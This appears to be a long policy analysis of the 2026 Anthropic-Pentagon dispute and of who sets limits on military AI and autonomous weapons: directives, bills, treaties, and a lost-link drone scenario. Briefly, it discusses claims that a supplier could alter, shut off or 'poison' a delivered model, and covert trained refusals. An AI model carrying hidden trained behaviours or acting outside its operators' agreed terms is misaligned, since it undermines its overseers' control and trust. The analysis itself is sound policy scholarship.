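CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticized the appeals ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling would let the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

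The petition was still pending in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Until the full court acts, the September ruling keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while the California ruling protects its business elsewhere. MeriTalk described a similar division after the preliminary rulings in April, when defense contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

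### Control once a model is in use

The lawsuits produced unusually clear evidence of how much control a supplier keeps after delivery. Once Anthropic has provided a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, according to evidence that the government did not rebut in the district court. The delivered copy does not change on its own. To change its behavior, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using it.

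This evidence undermined the government's first argument. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and government lawyers later argued that the company might "poison" a future version.

It also showed that Anthropic's two exclusions could do little by themselves. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, nothing could have stopped him unless Claude had been trained to refuse and recognized what he was doing.

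Trained behavior is the only form of control that stays in a delivered copy of a model, and testing may not reveal all of it. Suppose a model refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind, at random. A test with 1,000 such requests would miss the problem about 37 percent of the time (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). An accidental refusal during a battle is therefore a realistic worry, but it applies to any supplier's model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI models.

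A supplier that runs its model in the cloud keeps much more control. OpenAI can update the software that checks for violations, and says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, although it is close to the power that Michael had wrongly attributed to Anthropic. OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to do. The Pentagon's actions suggest that it cared more about who has the authority to set limits than about a supplier's technical ability to interfere.

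After delivery, most of a supplier's bargaining power comes from the next version. Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest models within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon has to keep returning to its suppliers. A company with a much better model can ask for conditions each time. In April, weeks after the designation, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

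The Pentagon has tried to reduce this dependence by signing more suppliers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, several companies agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology for "lawful operational use", and Michael called relying on any one partner "irresponsible". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* links the presidential memorandum of June 2026 to the same dispute and presents it as an attempt to prevent other companies from imposing their own limits.

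Changing suppliers still takes time. Even after calling Anthropic a threat, the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic could have used that period to press for its terms. Instead, Amodei offered to keep supplying the company's models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

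## How elected officials set and enforce limits

A supplier's limits apply only to its own products, so a rule for every weapon in the armed forces has to come from the government. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 72 percent of adults wanted a person to approve lethal force beforehand. To make that preference binding, officials have to write it down, decide which weapons it covers and check whether the military obeys. American officials have written a rule about human judgment, but it is looser than what those adults wanted.

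### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. An officer could therefore study a road, choose the hour and launch a truck-hunting drone without ever seeing a truck.

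Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three must approve it again before units receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Each panel has two civilian appointees and one officer. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research post. Only federal employees and service members may join the working group that advises the reviewers, so a supplier's engineers cannot join it.

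The reviewers check that the drone will stay within the area and time the commander intended and that, if it cannot, it will break off or ask an operator. They also check its testing and the risks to people and objects that are not targets. The directive sets no maximum error rate or strike threshold. Testing must meet a standard that fits the possible consequences of a mistaken strike, and the reviewers decide what that standard is.

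Many weapons don't need this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massive attacks, as long as they strike objects and not people. A similar exemption for weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massive. Pentagon officials might apply it to a supervised drone that destroys a missile truck to protect another drone, which is very different from a ship shooting down a missile.

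Changes to a weapon can trigger a review. If the army buys the truck-hunting drone without an autonomous mode, the drone is exempt until an update lets it choose which trucks to attack. An approved drone needs a new review if its algorithms or targets differ "substantially" from the approved version. Pentagon officials make the technical judgment of whether retraining its image classifier counts as substantial.

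The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The requirement for human judgment still applies, but senior officials skip the step where they verify that the weapon meets it.

### Changing the rule without a vote

Ashton Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in the same job. Congress did not vote on either version, and a later administration can rewrite or cancel the directive with a signature.

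NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. NSPM-11 also rescinded a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

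The 90 days ended on September 3. No revised text has turned up, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that Hegseth's January AI strategy had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. That reading seems premature, since the president ordered an update to the directive five months later, and legislators were still treating the requirement as current policy in June.

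The president is elected, so changing the policy by memorandum is not undemocratic in itself. Annual reviews could also keep the policy up to date with the technology. But they give officials a chance each year to loosen it, and voters are unlikely to read each version closely enough to notice.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, considered the 90-day deadline risky. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also suggested that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident in order to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. He asked for answers within two weeks, but a single senator can't compel a reply.

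### What Congress has put into law

Congress usually legislates on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly bill that sets defense policy. Three recent acts dealt with the directive, as Basumallik and colleagues describe:

- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to explain why.
- The act for 2025 requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
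- The act for 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason and state how long the waiver will last.

These duties give Congress information, usually after the decision has been made. If the deputy secretary waived the review of a drone on the first day of a month-long air campaign, the notice could lawfully arrive on the last day. The notice must be unclassified, which helps the public, but the Pentagon can put further details in a classified annex. The notice does not have to include the drone's error rate.

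A single error rate written into law would hardly suit both missile defense and truck hunting. Statutory standards can also become outdated and hard to change, as Basumallik and colleagues recognize. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring the Pentagon to set an error threshold for each weapon and report it to the committees.

Congress's strongest tool is its control over spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. Legislators can forbid spending on a weapon that lacks a feature they want, such as a working emergency stop. But Congress can control hardware through the budget better than it can control settings. Lowering a strike threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 costs nothing, so it wouldn't appear in a budget request.

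### The 2026 bills

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill. Most of the wording came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

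The draft would put the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the directive's review process into law, so that an administration could no longer drop them by memorandum. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons, intervene and take manual control, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. The draft would require the Pentagon to collect data on failures and near misses, and it would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

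These conditions amount to a human on the loop, not the prior approval that most of the public wanted. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions, used language closer to the public's when she told NOTUS, a political news site, that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would look like.

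The Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with rigorous human oversight, so the senators were also not trying to keep autonomous weapons out of the arsenal. A legislator could defend this policy as a fair reading of public opinion, since most Americans would build autonomous weapons if rivals did so first, but it is harder to defend as a response to the question about human approval.

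Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July because of the war with Iran, and most House Democrats opposed the House version for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued that voting for any defense measure in practice meant supporting the war. The House passed its version by 216 to 212. The Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its bill, short of the 60 votes needed.

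Democrats had written most of the proposed limits on military AI, but their party held up the bill that contained them. That may have been sensible, because a war matters more than a clause on autonomous weapons, but it shows how disputes over other issues can delay a popular rule that is part of a trillion-dollar bill. The House had also arranged to attach a contentious voter identification measure. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) reported in mid-September that the two chambers had yet to negotiate a common text.

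The executive branch can move faster than Congress. The Senate committee's draft recommended a law creating a command for robotics and autonomous systems, but Vincent reported that by December 2 officials had already issued deadlines for setting up Hegseth's own Autonomous Warfare Command.

### What legislators could learn about the Iran strikes

AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 strikes on Iran tests congressional oversight because the software reportedly helped select targets, even though people may have made every decision. Jungherr and colleagues note that reports of civilian casualties added to concerns about such software. Those reports don't establish whether AI caused any particular death, which is one thing a legislator would want to find out.

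The formal reports to Congress would have been little help to a senator who asked during the first week what level of confidence was required before the software listed a building as a target.

| Formal report to Congress | When it is due | Would it cover target-selection software? |
|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution report | Within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities | No, it covers the reasons, legal authority and expected scope of the operation |
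| Notice of a waiver | Within 30 days of the waiver | Probably not, because this software needs no senior review to waive |
| Briefing on a change to Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of the change | Only if the change concerns such software |
| Report on lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 | Probably not |
| Briefing on assessments of major AI systems | Within 30 days of completing them, which the Pentagon must do by January 2028 | Yes, if at least 500 people in the department use the software each year |

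The January 2028 deadline falls more than a year after the November 2026 congressional elections. The 500-user minimum could also exclude specialized software that a small targeting cell uses for very consequential decisions. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

Most of the gaps come from definitions. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. Even if Pentagon lawyers treated targeting software as part of a weapon, a system in which an operator selects each target would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A narrower Senate bill, Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), covers semi-autonomous weapons whose AI recommends or prioritizes targets, and requires accountable individuals for each system.

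Committees can also hold hearings and request closed briefings, where officials may discuss classified details. The senator might get her answer this way, but she couldn't share it with voters. The Pentagon has been reluctant to discuss even its ordinary reviews. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, and the outlet's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports similar silence.

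Legislators also need to know what to ask. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions. It still has researchers at the Congressional Research Service and auditors at the Government Accountability Office, but a committee member may have only a few defense aides, most of whom have probably never built software. A general could truthfully testify that a person approved every strike and that the software was 95 percent accurate in testing. A well-prepared senator would then ask whether the test images resembled Iranian cities and how often reviewers rejected a target.

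By March, pollsters were already asking the public about AI that selects targets. In a letter of June 12, Gallego asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent friendly fire from AI targeting recommendations, and whether it had assigned anyone to limit the civilian harm those recommendations might cause. His questions were about future safeguards and the people responsible for them, so even full answers would not have explained any strike in Iran.

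The Senate committee's proposals would help more. If the military kept records of target selection, an investigator could look up what the software proposed for a building that turned out to be a clinic, what score it gave and what the reviewer did next. Without such records, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the cause was a software error, an outdated map or a careless officer.

### Lawyers, inspectors and testers

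Congress can leave some of the checking to military lawyers, who must review an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon before the Pentagon buys or modifies it. They consider whether it complies with American and international law, particularly the law of war. They can stop a weapon that can't distinguish lawful targets from civilians, but they don't assess whether the public would accept the weapon. Two drones could both pass even if one had a much stricter strike threshold than the other.

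Inspectors general look for wrongdoing and waste inside government departments, and they report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Pentagon's inspector general could compare approval times with the military's claims about human control. The defense secretary can block an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must then be notified. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

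The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is probably the most useful of these officials for judging whether a drone works. Congress created the office in 1983 to separate the people testing a weapon from the people trying to get it into service. Under Directive 3000.09, the director sets standards for realistic tests and evaluates whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them. The office approves test plans only for major programs and others chosen for its oversight, so a cheap drone could fall outside its scope.

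Hegseth cut the office's staff by roughly half in 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons perform as expected against an enemy trying to fool them. If Congress adds this duty without restoring the money, the office may be unable to carry out the tests the law requires.

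### The Bundestag's two votes

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, votes on military deployments earlier than Congress usually does. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government generally needs the Bundestag's consent before sending armed forces into an operation abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must describe the mission, the area, the maximum number of troops, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it. In an emergency, the government may act first and ask for consent afterward. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent.

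The second vote is on equipment. The defense ministry brings contracts worth more than 25 million euros to the Bundestag's budget committee for approval, even when the budget already includes the money. American appropriators fund programs in great detail, but they don't normally approve individual contracts.

The dispute over armed drones shows how much this can matter. In 2018 the committee approved the lease of unarmed Heron TP drones from Israel. The governing parties had agreed that the Bundestag would decide separately on arming them, after a thorough legal and ethical debate. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, the junior partner in the government, refused to approve arming them. Bundestag committees approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

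Germany spent almost four years debating armed drones whose missiles a human pilot would fire, a much less controversial weapon than one that picks its own targets. Supporters of the drones complained that the delay left German soldiers abroad without protection. Opponents got a public debate before the military had the weapon, which Americans seldom get.

The German system has its own weakness, because a parliamentary government normally has a majority in the Bundestag, which has almost always approved deployments. In the drone case, a coalition partner blocked the government, and the opposition could not have done so alone. But the opposition can start an investigation without the majority's consent, because a quarter of the defense committee's members can force it to open a formal inquiry. In Congress, the majority party usually controls subpoenas. German soldiers can also complain directly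 to a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, so an operator who had two seconds to approve each target could report this without going through her commander.

Neither of the Bundestag's votes would set a strike threshold, the level of certainty required before a drone fires. A deployment request can mention armed drones without specifying that threshold, and Germany too generally keeps its rules of engagement secret. The German and American publics gave autonomous weapons similar ratings in the nine-country survey, so the differences in oversight come more from history and institutions than from current opinion about AI.

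### Geneva and the understanding with China

A treaty could bind several governments at once. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Its 128 parties met in Geneva in early September 2026 to consider a document that could lead to rules on autonomous weapons. Three diplomats said American and Russian opposition put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

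The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision that all the others support. A government that blocks a document may still support human control but object to a definition or to having any treaty at all. Even so, the talks gave the American executive branch a veto over an international rule without a vote in Congress.

The drafting that the states agreed to in November is due to take two years. A new protocol would bind only the countries that accept it, and the United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate supports it. American voters will therefore wait years for a treaty rule on human approval, and may never get one.

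Leaders can reach an understanding much faster. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

The word "involved" could describe a person who approves every strike or one who launches a drone and then stops supervising it. Without a text, legislators can't tell which the presidents meant, and neither country can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments both published statements that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Those statements were not legally binding either, but they gave Congress and the public specific words to hold the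 governments to.

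## The case for and against each group having the final say

When the public, officers and engineers disagree about the rules for autonomous weapons, someone has to decide whose judgment prevails. All three groups have good reasons to take part in these decisions, but giving any one of them the final say is harder to justify because that group could then overrule the other two.

### The public

The argument for the public begins with political equality. The armed forces kill in the name of all citizens and with their money, and no citizen's moral judgment counts for more than another's. A general knows far more than a nurse about how to destroy a convoy, but has no special knowledge of how many rocket launchers it is worth letting escape to avoid wrongly killing one family.

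International law also gives the public some standing. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, Millar and Moon argue that the Martens Clause, which appeals to the public conscience when existing law is unclear, was meant for cases like autonomous weapons. Experts disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires, and Millar and Moon want the public's moral judgment to help define it. This would give the public influence but not the final say.

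Critics reply that most people know little about these weapons and change their answers when pollsters reword the question. Millar and Moon illustrate the problem with an imaginary poll on whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Someone who has never heard of a phased cyclotron could still say yes because she wants to stop terrorists. Millar and Moon suspect that real polls have the same flaw. The Washington Post reported a 2012 survey on strikes against terrorist suspects under the headline "The American Public Loves Drones", but respondents may only have liked the idea of killing terrorists.

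Voters can set limits on military AI without technical knowledge. A parent can support a low speed limit outside a school without knowing how brakes work. Similarly, a voter can decide that a person must approve any strike on an occupied vehicle. She can also say roughly how many missed threats she would accept to prevent one wrongful strike, and engineers can convert that ratio into a threshold.

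Some evidence suggests that people understand the main distinction. Millar and Moon describe a 2012 study in which people supported remotely operated drones for practical reasons, such as soldiers' safety, but rejected autonomous drones on the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. However, the description of the remotely operated drone mentioned keeping pilots out of danger, which may have prompted some of the practical answers.

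A more serious difficulty is that the people most likely to die in a wrongful strike usually can't vote in the country that launches it. Equality among American voters does nothing to protect them. Millar and Moon argue that the public conscience cannot be the conscience of one nation. A national majority therefore has a good claim to set limits stricter than the laws of war, but not to loosen those laws.

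### The public and the administration in office

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, argued in February 2026 that it was undemocratic for Anthropic to limit military use of its AI. He objected to any company adding policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" and said new policies were up to the president, Congress and government agencies (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026).

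Michael was right that nobody elected Anthropic. But Congress has passed very little on military AI. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Congress hasn't decided which uses of AI the military may pursue, and the main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, so in practice a company that defers to "what Congress has passed" mostly defers to the Pentagon.

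The administration and the public can also want different things. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) argues that the demand for "all lawful uses" conflicts with public opinion, because 80 percent of adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slow development. That figure concerns AI in general, so the finding that 72 percent want a person to approve lethal force is more relevant. But someone could hold that view and still think the Pentagon should not be bound by a supplier's conditions.

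When the two disagree, the administration keeps its legal authority until Congress, a court or an election changes that. This is part of what Feaver meant by civilians' right to be wrong. But people choose a president for many reasons, so winning an election doesn't show that voters approve of a particular strike threshold.

A company also doesn't represent the majority just because it agrees with it. Rozenshtein suggests testing any rule about suppliers against a different administration. Suppose a president elected in 2028 wants to use xAI's models, and the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who cheered Anthropic would want the government to be able to drop xAI. If so, they should accept that the current government could drop Anthropic.

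Civilian control of the military doesn't guarantee that the public gets its way. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, argues that a narrow focus on civil-military relations can hide threats to democracy from newer, technological means of coercion rather than the military. For example, officers could obey an administration that ordered AI surveillance most voters would reject.

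### Officers

Officers can claim the final say because of their expertise, their legal responsibility and the risk to their own troops. The head of the Australian Army, Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, has described the military profession as resting on jurisdiction, expertise and self-regulation, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Jurisdiction here means the work society entrusts to the profession, which for an army is fighting on land.

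*Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), a U.S. Army War College monograph, warns that the military could lose the American people's trust if it cedes jurisdiction to outsiders. It argues that officers should make AI and data science part of their professional knowledge. That knowledge would help a general explain why a software update changed a drone's behavior.

An officer can also be court-martialed for ordering an unlawful attack, while the programmer who chose the drone's settings almost certainly won't be. It seems unfair to hold a commander responsible for a weapon whose rules she could not change. If a drone spares a truck that later fires rockets at her unit, she will have to write to the families of the soldiers killed.

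The main objection is that knowing how to achieve a goal is different from knowing which goals to choose. An officer can estimate how many more launchers would escape if the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but she can't establish from her training whether the civilians saved are worth the soldiers lost. The risk to her troops is a good reason to listen to her, but it also gives her a reason to put their lives ahead of those of foreign civilians, who may have no one to represent them when the decision is made.

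Self-regulation is also a weak safeguard when the profession has to judge its own mistakes. During the 2026 campaign in Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Nobody has publicly blamed an AI error, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation when the article appeared that summer. If the reporting is right, better software might not have helped, because the officers had already been warned.

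Officers don't all want the same thing. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, criticized the campaign against Anthropic in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, writing that "everyone loses in the end." Scott Rutter, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, instead attacked the company in Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026), but he also opposes letting the Pentagon dictate terms unchecked.

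### Engineers

Engineers know how their systems fail. The Google and OpenAI employees who supported Anthropic in court, including Google's chief scientist, warned that current AI is too immature for lethal autonomous weapons. An official who has only seen a successful demonstration should take that warning seriously.

Engineers also bear some moral responsibility for what they build. Someone who trains a drone to recognize trucks, knowing that it will attack them, shares responsibility for the result, even if a customer lawfully ordered the work. That gives her a reason to stop working on the drone, but it doesn't entitle her to decide what everyone else may build or how an army may fight.

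An engineer's technical knowledge has a similar limit. She may be the best person to say that the software mistakes ambulances for army trucks one time in 200. But whether that error rate is acceptable is a value judgment, and she is no better qualified to make it than a general or a nurse.

Nobody elected the engineers, and their employers have commercial interests. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford observes that Raytheon does not choose the targets of its missiles. He warns that if every contractor could veto particular uses on moral grounds, the military would face a patchwork of private restrictions.

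Commercial interests can work for or against limits. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he expected at least one competitor to offer the government whatever it wanted. That puts pressure on every supplier to loosen its terms. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* notes that Amodei's stance could help him recruit idealistic engineers, so a company may also benefit from having limits. Neither motive is evidence of whether a particular limit is good.

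Rutter objects that Anthropic's ethics are selective. Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, yet his company keeps building and selling it. Rutter doubts that such a company can claim moral authority over the military. This is a fair argument against treating Anthropic as a moral authority, but it doesn't show that the company's two limits are mistaken. Rutter himself calls its concerns about weapons and surveillance legitimate.

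The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends suppliers' restrictions as a layer of accountability. It called the Pentagon's demand reckless for assuming that AI can be trusted to target, watch and kill people. This argument supports keeping the engineers' check, but not giving engineers the final say.

An opinion article on Fox News proposes instead that the government own its core defense algorithms and train its own security-cleared AI engineers. This would free commanders from company policies, but government engineers would still choose the labels and defaults. It would also be expensive. Michael estimated that at least four American AI companies would together invest a trillion dollars over several years, close to the American defense budget for one year.

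### Refusing to build, setting conditions and controlling use

A supplier's "veto" can mean refusing to build a weapon, attaching conditions to a sale, or trying to control what the customer does afterward. Each of these needs a different justification, though people often discuss them as a single power.

Of the ways engineers could influence military AI, refusing to build it is the easiest to defend. Rozenshtein argues that companies may choose their customers and terms, but lose the government's business if they refuse. The government can then find another supplier, so refusing doesn't give engineers the final say. The argument weakens if only one company can build something the country urgently needs. Even then, forcing engineers to build a weapon they believe is unsafe seems a poor way to get a reliable one.

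Conditions on a sale are also defensible if the government knows them before it signs and can buy elsewhere. Michael complained that a company can't sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things". That is a sensible reason to reject the company's offer. But the harder a supplier is to replace, the more its conditions work like public rules.

Conditions are also hard to enforce. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute must usually keep working and seek compensation later. If the military used a model to direct a drone in breach of the contract, the company might win money months or years after the strike. Some AI deals appear to fall outside those rules, which leaves the company with whatever remedies it negotiated.

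Companies have a much weaker case for controlling how the military uses their AI after they sell it. A company that decides during an operation whether an attack may proceed has joined the chain of command without being subject to military law or accountable to voters. Rozenshtein compares this to Lockheed Martin selling the Pentagon an F-35 fighter and then telling it which missions to fly.

The Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting this kind of control. As an example, a defense official told reporters that when Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile, Amodei replied, in effect, that officials could call and work it out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

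The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both reject having the final say in principle. The Republic quotes Amodei as saying that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions." Altman told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Yet OpenAI can update the safety software that stands between the Pentagon and its model. Tillipman asks whether the software or the contract would prevail if the software blocked a use that the contract's "any lawful use" standard allowed.

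One approach is to treat a block as a condition of the sale if the Pentagon tests and accepts it before signing, and as company control over use if the company adds it later without the Pentagon's agreement. By this test, a refusal trained into a model is legitimate if the company discloses it in advance, but not if it keeps it secret, even if the engineers mean well.

### A drone that loses its radio link

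Suppose the truck-hunting drone is following a truck that its software rates 90 percent likely to be an enemy rocket launcher. A jammer cuts the radio link before the operator answers the drone's request to strike. No known survey of the public, officers or engineers covers this case, so each group's rule has to be inferred from its answers to broader questions.

| Rule | Link fails before the operator answers | Link fails after she approves |
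|---|---|---|
| Public: a person must approve lethal force | Hold fire | May strike |
| Officers: the commander sets the conditions before launch | Strike if those conditions allow it | May strike |
| Engineers: no lethal force without human oversight | Hold fire | Unclear, because nobody can now stop the attack |

The public's rule would forbid a strike on the truck even if the software put the probability that it was a launcher at 99 percent. If the truck was a launcher and then killed soldiers, the officials who adopted the rule would have to defend it to voters. If the drone fired despite the rule and killed a civilian driver, investigators would need to find out whether someone had changed the setting or the software had failed.

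The officers' rule depends on the commander. The officer who wanted 95 percent precision would presumably hold fire at 90 percent, while a commander with troops in range of the rockets might set the threshold at 80. The Pentagon is developing procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Such procedures could, for example, let the drone continue alone over empty desert but not over a town.

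Responsibility looks clearest under this rule, because the commander chose the conditions. Senator Schiff's bill would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. But strikes at a well-calibrated score of 0.90 will be wrongful one time in ten, so a civilian death wouldn't prove that the commander was careless. Investigators would also have to question whoever allowed her to set the threshold that low.

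Google and OpenAI employees set out the engineers' rule in an open letter, which Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) quotes as opposing "autonomously killing people without human oversight". RAND's respondents would probably make an exception for an incoming drone with nobody on board.

If a weapon's default setting led it to kill the wrong person, the engineer who chose the setting might feel responsible, but she would rarely be held legally liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over designs whose specifications the government had approved. The lost-link setting should therefore be in the weapon's written requirements, where an official has to sign for it.

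Prior approval doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the operator approves a truck that is 95 percent likely to be a lawful target, and then the link fails and the truck disappears under some trees. Two minutes later a similar truck comes out. The drone is 90 percent sure that it is the same one, and only one in twenty of the other trucks in the district is military. The probability that the truck in view is a lawful target is

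0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

A commander with a threshold of 0.95 would hold fire and one with a threshold of 0.80 would attack, yet both could truthfully say a human had approved the target. A better rule would cancel the approval whenever the drone loses sight of the truck, and voters could understand that rule without knowing the arithmetic.

The Senate's defense bill doesn't clearly settle the case, because its requirement that people be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" an attack can be read two ways. If people must have that ability at the moment of attack, a drone without a link must hold fire. If they need it only at launch, the drone may continue.

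Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagements. If a drone lost its link to its operator, nobody could use that time to intervene, so the window would help only if the drone also held fire by default. The law would also need an exception for fast attacks, such as Michael's example of a drone swarm approaching a base.

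### Dividing the authority

Since no group has a convincing claim to decide everything, several writers propose dividing the decisions. Daniel Castro of ITIF (2026) wants Congress to clarify the legal boundaries of military AI and the Pentagon to write a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability. Rozenshtein adds that only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president.

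This arrangement could also include independent technical certification. For the truck-hunting drone, Congress might require human approval for strikes on occupied vehicles, with that approval expiring if the drone loses its target. Officers would decide when and where to use the drone within those limits. Technical experts outside the program would jam its radio to check that it holds fire, and would test whether its scores are accurate. Engineers would keep the right to refuse the work.

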